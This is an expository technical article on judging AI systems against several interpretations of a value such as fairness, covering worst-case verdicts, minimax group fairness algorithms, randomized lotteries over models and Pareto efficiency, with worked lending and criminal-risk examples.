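# Worst-Case Compliance: Minimax and Distributionally Robust Methods Across Groups and Interpretations of a Value

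## Readings of a value and the worst-case verdict

Worst-case compliance is a standard for judging whether a system respects a value, such as fairness or harmlessness, when people can reasonably define that value in more than one way. The system complies only if it passes under every reasonable definition. Most of the mathematics comes from work in statistics and machine learning on a related problem, which is how to build a predictor that works acceptably for the group of people it serves worst. Minimax methods choose the system whose largest loss is as small as possible, where loss is a number that measures how badly the system does. Distributionally robust optimization trains a system against a collection of possible populations instead of only the one in the data.

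As Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems*, concepts such as fairness have several reasonable definitions, so it is often unclear what an evaluator should measure, and many evaluations never define the concept at all. In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) note that a language model given the rule "minimize harm" could count only physical harm, or could include emotional and reputational harm. A chatbot that refuses every dangerous request but humiliates its users would comply with the rule under the first reading but not the second.

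### From a value to a test

*Governance by Glass-Box* (Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues, 2019) describes a procedure for turning a value into a test. In the interpretation stage, designers and stakeholders translate the value into norms, and the norms into requirements on only the system's inputs and outputs. A statement of the form "X counts as Y in context C" connects each norm to its value. In a mortgage system, for example, revealing only what the tax agency already holds might count as respecting the customer's privacy, and the matching requirement is that no other personal data enter the system. In the observation stage, an auditor checks the system's behaviour against the requirements by monitoring, simulation or formal proof. The auditor never has to look inside the system, so the same requirements can apply to a neural network and a hand-written set of rules.

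Aler Tubella and colleagues' main example is fairness in mortgage lending, which can mean fairness between the bank and the customer, between one customer and another, or over time. Under the first reading, a norm might require the bank to lend whenever the monthly payments stay below 30% of the customer's expected income. Under the second, customers in the same five-year age bracket, with monthly incomes within $100 of each other, should get the same decision on loans that differ by no more than $5,000. The paper uses these numbers to show where setting a norm requires judgement, and does not defend them. For example, if "income" means expected income over ten years rather than one, the norm favours people with permanent jobs.

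Checks also have to be practical to run. The 30% norm is easy to monitor, while comparing each decision with every earlier one is not, so there is an obvious risk of choosing the norm for that reason alone. *Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) makes the broader criticism that focusing on measurable requirements confines the approach to technical compliance, when AI systems work inside social arrangements that such requirements miss. This criticism is fair and applies to everything that follows, because a system can pass every written check and still violate the value.

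The approach does make it possible to check one system against several interpretations of one value. *A Clearer View on Fairness*, by Mendez, Kampik and colleagues, develops this into small formal pipelines, each of which takes an outcome and returns true or false. In its example of a childcare subsidy, one pipeline checks that every family receives the same amount, and another checks that every family receives the same amount per child. If a family with one child and a family with two each receive $1,000, the first pipeline returns true and the second returns false. Both results are correct for the same payments, and they differ because the pipelines interpret fairness differently.

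### Readings, tolerances and the admissible set

A *reading* is an interpretation of this kind that is precise enough to score a system. *Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) separates the process of producing one into two steps. People first narrow a broad "background concept" into an explicit definition, then build an instrument, such as a classifier or a set of instructions for annotators, to measure what the definition describes. Separating the steps lets people who know nothing about machine learning debate the definition. Both steps affect the result, though. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) tested five language models on hiring, lending and medical triage decisions. The largest measured effect came from a candidate's position in the list, and no demographic difference survived statistical correction. An audit run in one format therefore certifies a system only for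 that format.

A reading $r$ assigns a system $h$ a loss $L_r(h)$, where lower is better. The *tolerance* $\tau_r$ is the largest acceptable loss, and the *verdict* under $r$ is a pass when $L_r(h) \le \tau_r$ and a fail otherwise. Setting the tolerance is itself a choice about the value. *A fairness threshold is not a portable standard* (2026) illustrates this with simulated cities in which outcomes cluster by neighbourhood for innocent reasons. An auditor who calibrated the test to a world where outcomes depend on merit alone declared 15.9% of the fair cities unfair. An auditor who used the same disparity statistic but calibrated it to the true fair world declared 5.3% unfair.

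The *admissible set* $R$ contains the readings that count towards the combined verdict, and someone has to choose them. For interpretations of written rules, He and colleagues offer one test: a reasonable interpretation relies on the text of the rule, has a legal or practical justification, and reaches its judgement without contradicting itself. These conditions exclude nonsense but still admit many readings. When five language models judged whether responses complied with 56 rules adapted from the constitution that Anthropic had written for its model Claude, they disagreed in more than half of the scenarios for 20 of the rules. Some of that disagreement may be plain error by the judges, which the counts do not separate from differences in interpretation. He and colleagues respond by rewriting rules, or instructing the judges how to read them, until the judges agree more often. Worst-case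 compliance instead accepts the disagreement and requires the system to satisfy every admissible reading.

Whoever chooses the set of readings should do so before seeing the scores. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) cites earlier work in which different design and evaluation choices gave one model very different fairness scores, which lets an interested party "hack" the metric by picking among those choices.

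### Three ways to combine the verdicts

Suppose the admissible set holds $m$ readings with a common tolerance $\tau$. The worst-case rule passes the system when

$$\max_{r \in R} L_r(h) \le \tau.$$

Under the average rule, $h$ passes when $\frac{1}{m}\sum_{r \in R} L_r(h) \le \tau$. Under the majority rule, $h$ passes when $L_r(h) \le \tau$ for more than half of the readings $r \in R$.

A small lending example shows how the three differ. Groups A and B have 100 applicants each. In group A, 50 are creditworthy, meaning they would repay, and in group B, 20 are. A perfect classifier approves exactly those 70 people. We can score it under three common readings of fairness, using the gap between the groups as the loss and 0.10 as the tolerance.

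| Reading: the groups should have equal... | Group A | Group B | Gap | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| approval rates (demographic parity) | 50/100 = 0.50 | 20/100 = 0.20 | 0.30 | fail |
| true positive rates, the share of creditworthy applicants approved (equal opportunity) | 50/50 = 1 | 20/20 = 1 | 0 | pass |
| precision, the share of approved applicants who are creditworthy (predictive parity) | 50/50 = 1 | 20/20 = 1 | 0 | pass |

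The average gap is 0.10, so the classifier barely passes on average. It also passes by majority, two to one, but it fails in the worst case because the largest gap, 0.30, is three times the tolerance.

More accuracy could not help it, since the classifier already makes no errors. For any classifier that approves someone in each group, precision equals the true positive rate times the share of creditworthy applicants, divided by the approval rate. If two groups have equal precision and equal, nonzero true positive rates, the ratio of their approval rates must equal the ratio of their shares of creditworthy people, here 2.5 to 1. Exact equality under all three readings is therefore impossible. The other two readings can hold together without equal approval rates. *Review of Mathematical frameworks for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2020) shows that equal true positive rates and equal precision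 are compatible even for imperfect predictors and groups with different shares of positive cases, though the false positive rates then differ. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (2018) reports that demographic parity is compatible with equal false positive and false negative rates only if the groups have equal shares of positive cases or the predictor is useless.

One response is that demographic parity should never have been in the set. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) argues roughly this, because demographic parity rules out the ideal predictor, which matches the actual outcome and so "can hardly be considered discriminatory". Someone who thinks the difference in creditworthiness is itself the product of past unfairness will not be persuaded. The worst-case verdict depends on this dispute, since removing demographic parity changes the result from a clear fail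 to a perfect score.

The average has a different weakness, which is that it depends on which readings are included. Dropping the precision reading raises the average gap to 0.15, a fail, while adding a fourth reading that the classifier satisfies lowers it to 0.075, a comfortable pass. A lender could therefore pass by proposing near-duplicates of readings it already meets. The maximum stays at 0.30 in every case. Averages also hide the conflict between readings, which is why *KAISEN* (2026), an auditing method for clinical risk models, reports a list of metrics. In its tests on synthetic data, the model with the better-calibrated probabilities was the less reliable fix for unfairness, and a single aggregate score would have hidden this.

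Real systems show the same pattern less neatly. Amsterdam built a model to flag welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* compares its treatment of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under four readings. The model flagged 53.0% of non-Dutch applicants and 34.6% of Dutch ones. Among people who had done nothing to warrant investigation, it flagged 43.9% of non-Dutch applicants and 25.9% of Dutch ones. It wrongly flagged 17.7% of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of all Dutch ones. Among the people it flagged, it was wrong about 33.3% of non-Dutch applicants and 39.6% of Dutch ones. At a tolerance of 0.10, the model would fail under the first two readings and pass under the last two. Non-Dutch applicants fare worse under the first three readings, and Dutch applicants fare worse under the fourth.

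The city chose the third reading, wrongful flags as a share of the group, to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It did not treat a gap of four points as small, because non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged. A reading therefore has to specify whether its score is a difference or a ratio. Reweighting the training data largely closed that gap, but the gap under the last reading grew. Lighthouse Reports calls this kind of trade-off mathematically guaranteed, which is too strong. When groups are unequal, a model cannot achieve equality under every reading at once, but a more accurate model can narrow two gaps together.

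### Why anyone would choose by the worst case

The worst-case verdict judges a system that already exists. The corresponding rule for choosing among systems is older. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered an experimenter who must pick a decision procedure $\delta$ without knowing the true probability distribution $F$ of the data. The risk $r(F,\delta)$, meaning the expected loss plus the cost of experimenting, depends on both. A *minimax* procedure makes the largest risk over all possible $F$ as small as it can be. With readings in place of distributions, the minimax system is

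$$h^{*} \in \arg\min_{h} \max_{r \in R} L_r(h).$$

If any available system passes the worst-case test at a common tolerance, $h^{*}$ passes too, so if $h^{*}$ fails, no available system satisfies every reading at that tolerance.

Wald thought the minimax solution reasonable when a prior distribution, a set of probabilities over the possible $F$, "does not exist or is unknown to the experimenter". A prior over readings of a value arguably does not exist. It is hard to say what a 0.4 probability that fairness *means* equal approval rates would measure, and no future observation will show whether fairness does mean that. Equal weights would not be neutral, because they depend on how finely someone has divided the readings, as the lender's near-duplicates showed.

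Wald also described the problem as a game in which Nature picks the distribution. He granted that Nature can hardly want to hurt the experimenter, and held only that it is "perhaps not unreasonable" to behave as if it did. (The economist John Harsanyi later objected that such caution can let a remote possibility dictate the choice.) The imagined opponent has a plainer job in the mathematics. For any fixed system,

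$$\max_{r \in R} L_r(h) = \max_{w} \sum_{r \in R} w_r L_r(h),$$

where the weights $w_r$ are non-negative and add up to one. The adversary, the player who chooses $w$, does best by putting everything on the least favourable reading. So a system that passes in the worst case passes under every weighted average, and people who disagree about the weights can still agree that it complies. The perfect lending classifier has no such standing. It passes for anyone who gives demographic parity a weight of at most one third, and fails for everyone else.

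### Putting readings in the place of groups

Most of the later theory concerns groups of people. Its central quantity is also the largest number in a list, with one loss for each group, so the theory may translate from groups to readings of a value.

| In work on groups | For readings |
|---|---|
| a group $g$ | a reading $r$ |
| the loss on that group's data, $L_g(h)$ | the loss under that reading, $L_r(h)$ |
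| the worst-off group | the least favourable reading |
| a mixture of groups | a weighted average of readings |
| the list of named groups | the admissible set |

The translation from groups to readings is an inference from the shared form of the two problems. Matching symbols do not make a theorem about groups true of readings, so each theorem's assumptions about the losses need checking. Two differences between groups and readings cause most of the problems with the translation.

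The first difference between groups and readings is in the data. Each group has its own people, and $L_g(h)$ is normally an average over them, whereas different readings score the same decisions about the same people. A flexible enough model can learn to treat the groups differently and so serve each of them well, and collecting more data from a small group improves its noisy estimate. But the lender cannot approve an applicant under one reading and refuse the same applicant under another, and more applicants will not shrink a gap that reflects a real conflict between definitions. Retraining the classifier can change the decisions, but all the readings still apply to each new set. Many fairness scores are also differences between group averages rather than averages over individuals, which matters for any algorithm that trains on one example at a time.

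The second difference is scale. Work on groups usually applies one loss to everybody, so an error rate of 0.2 is twice as bad as 0.1 whichever group suffers it. Readings may be measured in rates, dollars or statistical distances, and taking the maximum without rescaling selects whichever has the largest numbers. Alsayed (2026) faced this problem in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, which compares fairness metrics for face recognition. He rescaled each metric to run from 0 to 1 between its lowest and highest observed values, and left out a distance between score distributions because its scale and meaning were too different. (The study grouped people by the initial letters of their names, so its findings about bias are weak evidence.) Rescaling by the observed range also hides how serious a disparity is, because it stretches trivial and grave disparities to fill the same interval.

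Dividing each loss by its own tolerance is enough for a verdict, and the system passes when $\max_r L_r(h)/\tau_r \le 1$. When choosing between systems, however, the scaling can decide the winner. Suppose two readings have tolerances of 0.10 and 0.02, and that system X has losses of 0.20 and 0.03 under them, while system Y has losses of 0.12 and 0.06. Y is the minimax choice by raw loss, with a maximum of 0.12 against 0.20, but X is the minimax choice after dividing by the tolerances, with a maximum of 2 against 3. Both systems fail the verdict because both of these ratios exceed 1. Another common scaling, regret, subtracts from each loss the lowest loss that any available system achieves under the same reading, and it can also change the winner.

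## Minimax group fairness: training against the worst-off group

With groups of people, the scaling problem mostly disappears, because they usually share one loss. Diana, Gill and colleagues (2021), in *Minimax Group Fairness*, give an algorithm, MinimaxFair, that finds the minimax system by playing out the game between a learner and the adversary. (Martinez and colleagues had proposed the same criterion a year earlier, with an algorithm called APStar that had no proof of convergence.)

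Suppose the data fall into $K$ groups $G_1,\dots,G_K$, and a loss $\ell$ between 0 and 1 scores each prediction. The loss of group $k$ is the average over its members,

$$L_k(h) = \frac{1}{|G_k|}\sum_{(x,y)\in G_k} \ell(h(x),y),$$

and the aim is to find

$$h^{*} \in \arg\min_{h \in \Delta(H)} \max_{1\le k\le K} L_k(h).$$

Here $H$ is the class of models the developer is willing to fit, such as all linear regressions, and $\Delta(H)$ is the set of lotteries over those models. A lottery's loss for a group is the group's expected loss under a model drawn from the lottery. Allowing lotteries makes the problem much easier to solve but causes most of the difficulty in using the solution.

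A developer could instead train a separate model for each group, but that does not work when groups overlap, as race and sex do. It also requires each person's group membership as an input to the finished system, which the law may forbid in credit or insurance. MinimaxFair needs group labels only during training, but Diana and colleagues also gave their models the labels as inputs, so their experiments do not show how well the method works without those inputs. With a shared model, plentiful data from one group can also partly make up for a small sample from a related one, as *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) points out.

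### The game, round by round

Each group starts with a weight $\lambda_k$ equal to its share of the data, so for groups that do not overlap, the first model is the one that average-loss training would produce. In round $t$ the learner fits

$$h_t \in \arg\min_{h\in H} \sum_k \lambda_k L_k(h),$$

which is ordinary training with some records counting for more than others. The adversary, whom Diana and colleagues call the regulator, looks at the losses of $h_t$ and multiplies every weight:

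$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \lambda_k \exp(\eta\, L_k(h_t)).$$

The step size $\eta$ controls how fast the weights change. Because the growth compounds, a group on which the models keep performing badly soon dominates the training. After $T$ rounds, the algorithm returns the lottery that picks one of $h_1,\dots,h_T$ with equal probability.

An example with two groups and two models shows this. Model 1 has a loss of 0.10 on group A and 0.40 on group B. Model 2 has a loss of 0.30 on group A and 0.20 on group B. Suppose that group A makes up 60% of the data and that $\eta = 1$. The table shows the weights rescaled to sum to one.

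| Round | Weight on A | Weighted loss of model 1 | Weighted loss of model 2 | Learner picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 0.2200 | 0.2600 | model 1 |
| 2 | 0.526 | 0.2421 | 0.2526 | model 1 |
| 3 | 0.452 | 0.2645 | 0.2452 | model 2 |
| 4 | 0.476 | 0.2571 | 0.2476 | model 2 |
| 5 | 0.501 | 0.2496 | 0.2501 | model 1 |

From round 5 on, the learner repeats a cycle of model 1 once, then model 2 three times. Each use of model 1 multiplies B's weight relative to A's by $e^{0.3}$, and each use of model 2 multiplies it by $e^{-0.1}$, so three uses of model 2 undo one use of model 1. Using model 1 a quarter of the time gives group A a loss of $0.25 \times 0.10 + 0.75 \times 0.30 = 0.25$, and group B a loss of $0.25 \times 0.40 + 0.75 \times 0.20 = 0.25$. No lottery can do better, because an adversary who puts half the weight on each group gives both models a weighted loss of exactly 0.25.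 The best single model is model 2, whose largest group loss is 0.30.

The general proof turns on the adversary's regret. (This is the usual term in game theory, and it differs from the regret of a system under a reading.) After $T$ rounds, the adversary can ask how much average loss it would have caused by backing one group throughout. Its average regret is the amount by which the best such choice beats what it actually caused. The exponential rule keeps this below $\sqrt{\ln K/(2T)}$, whatever models the learner plays. If the average regret is at most $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda_{t,k}$ are the rescaled weights in round $t$, then

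$$\max_k \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} L_k(h_t) \;\le\; \frac{1}{T}\sum_t\sum_k \lambda_{t,k}L_k(h_t)+\varepsilon \;\le\; \mathrm{OPT}+\varepsilon.$$

The left-hand side is the worst group's loss under the final lottery, and OPT is the lowest value any lottery can achieve. The first inequality is the definition of low regret. The second holds because the learner sees the weights before it moves and fits the best model for them. Its weighted loss in each round is therefore no higher than that of the true minimax lottery, which never exceeds OPT. Neither player can then gain more than $\varepsilon$ by switching strategies, which game theorists call an approximate equilibrium.

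Setting the regret bound equal to $\varepsilon$ gives

$$T = \frac{\ln K}{2\varepsilon^2}.$$

For 10 groups and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, that is about 461 rounds, each of which fits one model. With 1,000 groups, it would take only 1,382 rounds, but halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples the number of rounds.

The proof assumes that the learner finds the best model in every round. *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives* (Chen, Lucier and colleagues, 2017) relaxes this assumption. If each fitted model has a weighted loss within a factor $\alpha$ of the best possible, the lottery's worst loss is at most $\alpha \cdot \mathrm{OPT}$ plus an error that shrinks with the number of rounds. The theorem covers any finite list of loss functions on a common set of solutions, not just losses for groups of people. In the paper's experiment with handwritten digits, the losses came from different ways of corrupting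 the images. Readings of a value are also loss functions on a common set of systems, so it is reasonable to infer that the theorem covers them too. The hard part is training a system on a weighted sum of the readings' losses when some of those losses are gaps between groups, which ordinary training software does not minimize.

Refitting a model hundreds of times is also slow. *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness* (2020) proposes a method that needs less computation. It repeatedly takes one example from the currently worst-off group and updates the model on it. For convex problems such as logistic regression, this provably converges to a minimax solution.

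### What a lottery promises

A bank that trains with MinimaxFair still has to decide whether to draw a new model for each applicant or draw once and keep the result. If it draws for each applicant, each group's average loss in the example approaches the guaranteed 0.25 over many decisions, but two identical applicants may receive different answers on the same day. If it draws once, there is a one-in-four chance that group B has a loss of 0.40 for as long as the system runs; otherwise, group A has a loss of 0.30. At a tolerance of 0.25, the lottery between the two models passes the worst-case verdict, but neither model does on its own.

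The difference can be much larger. Larsen, Montasser and Zhivotovskiy (2024), in *Derandomizing Multi-Distribution Learning*, describe $k$ groups and $k$ models, where each model is wrong about everyone in a different group and right about everyone else. Drawing a model uniformly at random gives every group an expected error of $1/k$, yet each model has a worst-group error of 1. With ten groups, an auditor who examined the lottery would report an error of 10% for every group, but the model drawn would be wrong about everyone in one group. An auditor therefore has to test the model the bank actually runs, unless the bank draws again for each decision.

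Chen and colleagues show that if the loss is convex in the prediction, as squared error and log-loss are, averaging the predictions of all $T$ models gives a single predictor with the same guarantee. Averaging does not work for yes-or-no decisions, since the average of an approval and a refusal is not a decision. *Parameter-Free Non-Ergodic Extragradient Algorithms for Solving Monotone Variational Inequalities* (Shen and Kılınç-Karzan, 2026) presents methods that need no averaging because their last model converges to the solution. In tests on minimax group fairness with synthetic data (one instance had 10 groups of 200 people), these methods reached high precision in roughly 10,000 iterations. Their theory also requires convexity, and the tests measured how closely the methods solved the training problem, not how well the models performed on new people.

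Without convexity, the difficulty of finding a good deterministic classifier depends on whether the features predict the outcome in the same way in every group. Under a standard assumption in complexity theory, Larsen and colleagues prove that when the same features go with repayment in one group and default in another, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a near-optimal deterministic classifier, even if ordinary training is easy. When the relationship is the same in every group, they can convert the lottery into a deterministic classifier by drawing a model in advance for each possible input and always using that model for that input. An applicant who applies twice with the same details therefore gets the same answer. The effects of the random draws roughly cancel out within every group, except for very common inputs, which need separate treatment.

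Insisting on one model from the original class can also require more data. *Optimal Multi-Distribution Learning* (2023) proves that learning such a model can take on the order of $dk/\varepsilon^2$ examples, where $d$ measures the flexibility of the class and $k$ is the number of groups, while a lottery over models takes about $(d+k)/\varepsilon^2$. With $d = 100$ and $k = 10$, and ignoring constants and logarithms, that is $1{,}000/\varepsilon^2$ examples for the single model and $110/\varepsilon^2$ for the lottery.

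Readings look more like the hard case, although this is an inference because the proofs concern groups. Two readings can require opposite decisions about the same applicant, much as the same features can be associated with opposite outcomes in two groups. Readings that compare groups raise a further problem when the model is chosen at random. Suppose one model's approval rate is 0.30 higher for group A and another's is 0.30 higher for group B. Choosing between them by coin toss satisfies demographic parity exactly in expectation, but whichever model is chosen violates it by 0.30.

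Tossing a separate coin for each person, by contrast, gives both groups the same approval rate over many decisions. In an example from *On the Power of Randomization in Fair Classification and Representation* (2024), the only deterministic classifiers that satisfy demographic parity give everyone the same answer and have a loss of 1/2. A rule that randomizes person by person satisfies it with a loss of 3/8. However, people may not accept a coin toss as a fair way to decide on a loan.

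### A cap on every group's loss

Several minimax systems may exist with different overall losses, and the exact minimax solution may give up a lot of overall accuracy for a tiny gain to one group. Diana and colleagues therefore also solve a relaxed problem. The developer chooses a cap $\gamma$, no lower than OPT, and looks for the lottery with the lowest overall loss among those that keep every group under the cap:

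$$\min_{h\in\Delta(H)} L(h) \quad\text{subject to}\quad L_k(h)\le\gamma \ \text{ for every } k.$$

The cap plays the same role as a common tolerance in the worst-case verdict, so the relaxed problem is to find the most accurate system that passes for every group. In the two-group game, with 60% of the data in group A, the minimax lottery has an overall loss of 0.25. Raising the cap from 0.25 to 0.30 lets the learner use model 1 half the time. Group A's loss falls to 0.20, group B's rises to 0.30, and the overall loss falls to 0.24. At a cap of 0.40, the learner can always use model 1, which lowers the overall loss to 0.22.

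The algorithm, MinimaxFairRelaxed, starts with a penalty $\lambda_k = 0$ for each group. The learner minimizes $\sum_k (p_k + \lambda_k) L_k(h)$, where $p_k$ is the group's share of the data, and the adversary then sets

$$\lambda_k \leftarrow \max\big(\lambda_k + \eta\,(L_k(h_t)-\gamma),\ 0\big).$$

A group's penalty grows while its loss is above the cap and shrinks while its loss is below. The final lottery has an overall loss within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible, and no group exceeds the cap by more than $\varepsilon$. The second guarantee holds because the proof lets the adversary set a penalty as high as $1/\varepsilon$ per unit of excess loss. Exceeding the cap by more than $\varepsilon$ would then add more than 1 to the learner's objective, and no reduction in overall loss could offset that, since the overall loss is never more than 1. A developer who has to pass at a tolerance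 of exactly $\tau$ should therefore set the cap at $\tau - \varepsilon$, if that is still achievable.

The bound on the number of rounds is much larger here, at $\frac{1}{4\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}+2K\right)^2$. For 10 groups and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, it is 17.6 million, compared with 461 for MinimaxFair. Hardly anyone will fit that many models, so a developer usually has to stop early and check the losses directly.

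Those losses come from the training data, and new people may fare differently. Let $n_k$ be the number of examples from group $k$ and $d$ the VC dimension of the model class, a standard measure of its flexibility. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between group $k$'s training loss and its true expected loss is at most of order

$$\sqrt{\frac{d\log n_k+\log(1/\delta)}{n_k}}.$$

The guarantee for the worst group is limited by the largest of these gaps, which belongs to the smallest group. By this formula, a group of 100 people has a margin of error more than seven times that of a group of 10,000, and collecting more data from the large group does not reduce the small group's margin. Readings share the same data, so none has a smaller sample than another, but we can infer that any reading that compares groups is subject to the uncertainty of the smallest group it compares.

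Protecting privacy makes it even harder to train well for small groups. Zhou and Bassily (2024), in *Differentially Private Worst-group Risk Minimization*, study training under differential privacy, which limits how much the finished model can reveal about any one person. One of their algorithms has two sources of error. The first is roughly the usual sampling error for a group of average size. The second comes from the privacy protection. It grows with the number of groups and the size of the model, and shrinks as the total data grow or the privacy requirement loosens.

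### The experiments

Diana and colleagues tested both algorithms on real data, mostly by looking at how well they solved the training problem.

| Data | Records | Groups | Prediction | Losses reported on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communities and Crime | 1,594 US communities | race | violent crime rate | training data |
| Bike | 8,760 hours of bike rentals in Seoul | season | number of bikes rented | training data, plus a separate test with 25% held out |
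| COMPAS | 4,904 people arrested in Broward County, Florida | race and sex | reoffending within two years | training data |
| Marketing | 45,211 customers of a Portuguese bank | job | subscribing to a term deposit | training data |
| Internet Traffic | 50,790 network connections | protocol | attack or normal connection | training data and 25% held out |

The first two use linear regression, where a computer can find the best model for any non-negative weights exactly, so the theory applies in full. On Communities, average-loss training served communities with a Black plurality worst and those with a white plurality best. MinimaxFair shifted weight from the second group to the first until the largest mean squared error was slightly under 0.02, at some cost in overall error. Three of the four groups finished with nearly equal errors, and white communities did slightly better. This pattern is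 common, because the learner can usually keep trading one group's loss for another's until at least two groups tie for worst. (The paper gives the worst group's starting error as 0.3. Cutting it by a factor of fifteen just by reweighting a linear regression would be remarkable, so this may be a misprint.)

On the Bike dataset, the minimax solution was compared with that of an established algorithm that equalizes error across groups. The two differed only in autumn and winter, where equalizing raised the error to the minimax level without improving predictions for spring or summer. Equalizing can require negative weights on some examples, which make the regression problem non-convex. The comparison depended on the weights happening to stay positive on this dataset.

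The most striking result is on COMPAS, where minimax training gave the worst-off group an error rate of about 0.325 and some groups rates as low as 0.295. Equalizing error gave every group a rate between 0.38 and 0.39, which was worse for all of them. Both methods used the same kind of base classifier, which makes the comparison fairer. But Diana and colleagues observe that one way to equalize errors optimally is to take the minimax solution and deliberately add mistakes for the better-served groups. In principle, this would give every group an error rate of about 0.325, though overlapping groups make it harder to arrange. The further rise to 0.38 or more therefore happened because the equalizing algorithm didn't find a better solution, not because equal error rates required it.

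They also used COMPAS to cap false positive rates, where a false positive is a person wrongly predicted to reoffend. The most accurate model had a rate of about 0.37 for its worst group. With a cap of 0.05, the overall error was 0.39. A cap of zero, which a classifier can meet by never predicting that anyone will reoffend, raised the overall error to 0.44. Allowing a 5% false positive rate in the worst group, rather than zero, therefore improves accuracy by five percentage points. All of these COMPAS figures were measured on the training data, so the results for new defendants could be worse.

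The held-out tests are more encouraging, but they use larger groups and less sensitive subjects. On Bike, the errors for all four seasons were nearly identical on the training and held-out data. On Internet Traffic, the largest group error rose from 0.0022 in training to 0.0029 on held-out data, a tiny absolute difference but an increase of about a third. The worst group also changed from one protocol to another, so someone who checked only the group that did worst in training would have missed the largest held-out error.

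Another weakness in classification is that the convergence proof does not cover the COMPAS results. The proof needs a learner that minimizes the loss exactly, and no efficient method is known for doing that with 0/1 loss, the natural loss for classification, which is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. Developers usually train on log-loss instead, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily. MinimaxFair then provably finds the minimax solution for log-loss, but this may not be the minimax solution for the error rate.

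A group can have a higher average log-loss than another but fewer mistakes. In a made-up example, 10% of group A's predictions are wrong and give the true outcome a probability of 0.01, while the rest give it 0.99. In group B, 30% are wrong and give the true outcome 0.45, while the rest give it 0.80. The average log-loss is 0.47 for group A and 0.40 for group B, so the adversary would raise the weight on group A, although group B has three times as many mistakes. On the Marketing data, the trade-off curves for log-loss and for mistakes had similar shapes, so using log-loss in place of mistakes did little harm there. Diana and colleagues call the method a "principled heuristic" for such cases, which seems right.

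### People who respond, and groups by the million

Applicants who know how a lender scores them may change what the lender sees, and some groups can do so more easily than others. *Minimax Group Fairness in Strategic Classification* (Diana, Sharifi-Malvajerdi and Vakilian, 2024) extends the game to this case. The learner publishes a classifier, people alter their features if approval is worth the cost, and the loss counts the mistakes that remain. The timing of the lottery matters again, because if people respond before the draw, the expected loss is no longer linear in the lottery's probabilities and the equilibrium argument fails. The 2024 method therefore draws the classifier first and shows people the result. Training still takes a number of rounds proportional to the logarithm of the number of groups, but everybody now faces the same draw, so the guarantee holds on average over possible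 draws and not necessarily for the one used. For a special class of manipulation costs, a second algorithm finds one deterministic classifier, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of groups, so it is practical only for a few groups.

The experiments used four datasets, with 30% of each held out for testing, and were repeated with eight random seeds. One crude rival method trained as if nobody would manipulate anything, then made every threshold stricter by the average amount that people could manipulate. When all groups could manipulate equally, it did nearly as well as the new method on three of the four datasets. When the smaller groups could manipulate more, its worst-group error rose to about 2.17 times that of the new method on heart-failure records, 1.42 times on German credit data and 1.17 times on COMPAS. These results are better evidence than the earlier COMPAS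 comparison because they come from held-out data, but some groups are very small. The smallest in the credit data has 50 people, so a typical test set includes about 15 of them.

Overlapping groups raise the opposite problem, because there can be too many of them. Twenty yes-or-no attributes define about a million intersections. The formula for $T$ gives only about 2,770 rounds for a million groups at $\varepsilon = 0.05$, but each round requires finding the worst-off group. Eaton, Hussing and colleagues (2025), in *Intersectional Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Large State and Constraint Spaces*, assume a search routine that can find it without checking every group in turn. They apply the game to reinforcement learning, where a system learns a policy for taking a series of actions, such as sending disaster relief to one neighbourhood after another. In a small simulated network with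 three groups, the policy with the highest total reward went to a high-reward location and stayed there. The trained lottery over policies soon gave every group the minimum average reward of 0.04.

Eaton and colleagues warn that any single policy in the lottery may still violate the requirements badly. They propose counting only shortfalls, so that a surplus under one policy cannot cancel a shortfall under another. However, their mathematical version applies this to the lottery's average, and they note that exactly the same lotteries satisfy the requirements as before, so a lottery that contains one terrible policy can still qualify. Counting each policy's shortfall before averaging would exclude that lottery, but then there might be no lottery that qualifies. They also suggest evaluating the policies individually and picking the best, which is less elegant but tests the policy that will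 be deployed.

One recent variant changes what counts as being worst off. Raw minimax can devote all its effort to a group that no model predicts well. *Maximin Relative Improvement* (2026) instead maximizes the smallest value of

$$\rho_k(h) = \frac{r_k^0 - L_k(h)}{r_k^0 - r_k^{*}},$$

where $r_k^0$ is group $k$'s loss under some baseline and $r_k^{*}$ is the lowest loss achievable for that group. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the group actually receives. Suppose two groups both start at 0.50, and the best achievable losses are 0.10 for group A and 0.40 for group B. Model X has losses of 0.35 and 0.40, and model Y has losses of 0.15 and 0.42. Raw minimax prefers X, whose largest loss is 0.40 against 0.42. But X gives group A only 37.5% of its possible improvement, while Y gives both groups at least 80%, so the new criterion prefers Y. Because the score has no units,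 it could also compare readings measured on different scales, though that is again an inference. Its weak point would be the baseline, since whoever chooses $r_k^0$ can change which group or reading counts as worst off.

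## Minimax Pareto fairness: avoiding harm that helps no one

Minimizing the largest loss says nothing about the other losses. Suppose one classifier gives three groups losses of 0.30, 0.30 and 0.30, and another gives them 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. Both have a maximum of 0.30, so plain minimax ranks them equally, although the second is better for two groups and worse for none. The second classifier *dominates* the first, and a classifier is *Pareto efficient* when no available classifier dominates it. Martinez, Bertran and Sapiro (2020), in *Minimax Pareto Fairness*, choose the smallest worst-group risk among efficient classifiers only:

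$$h^{*} \in \arg\min_{h\in\mathcal{P}} \max_a r_a(h).$$

Here $\mathcal{P}$ is the set of efficient classifiers and $r_a(h)$ is the expected loss of group $a$. If the three numbers were losses under three readings of a value, both systems would get the same worst-case verdict at any common tolerance. We can infer that efficiency across readings matters when choosing between systems, since picking the first would reduce compliance under two readings without improving it under the third.

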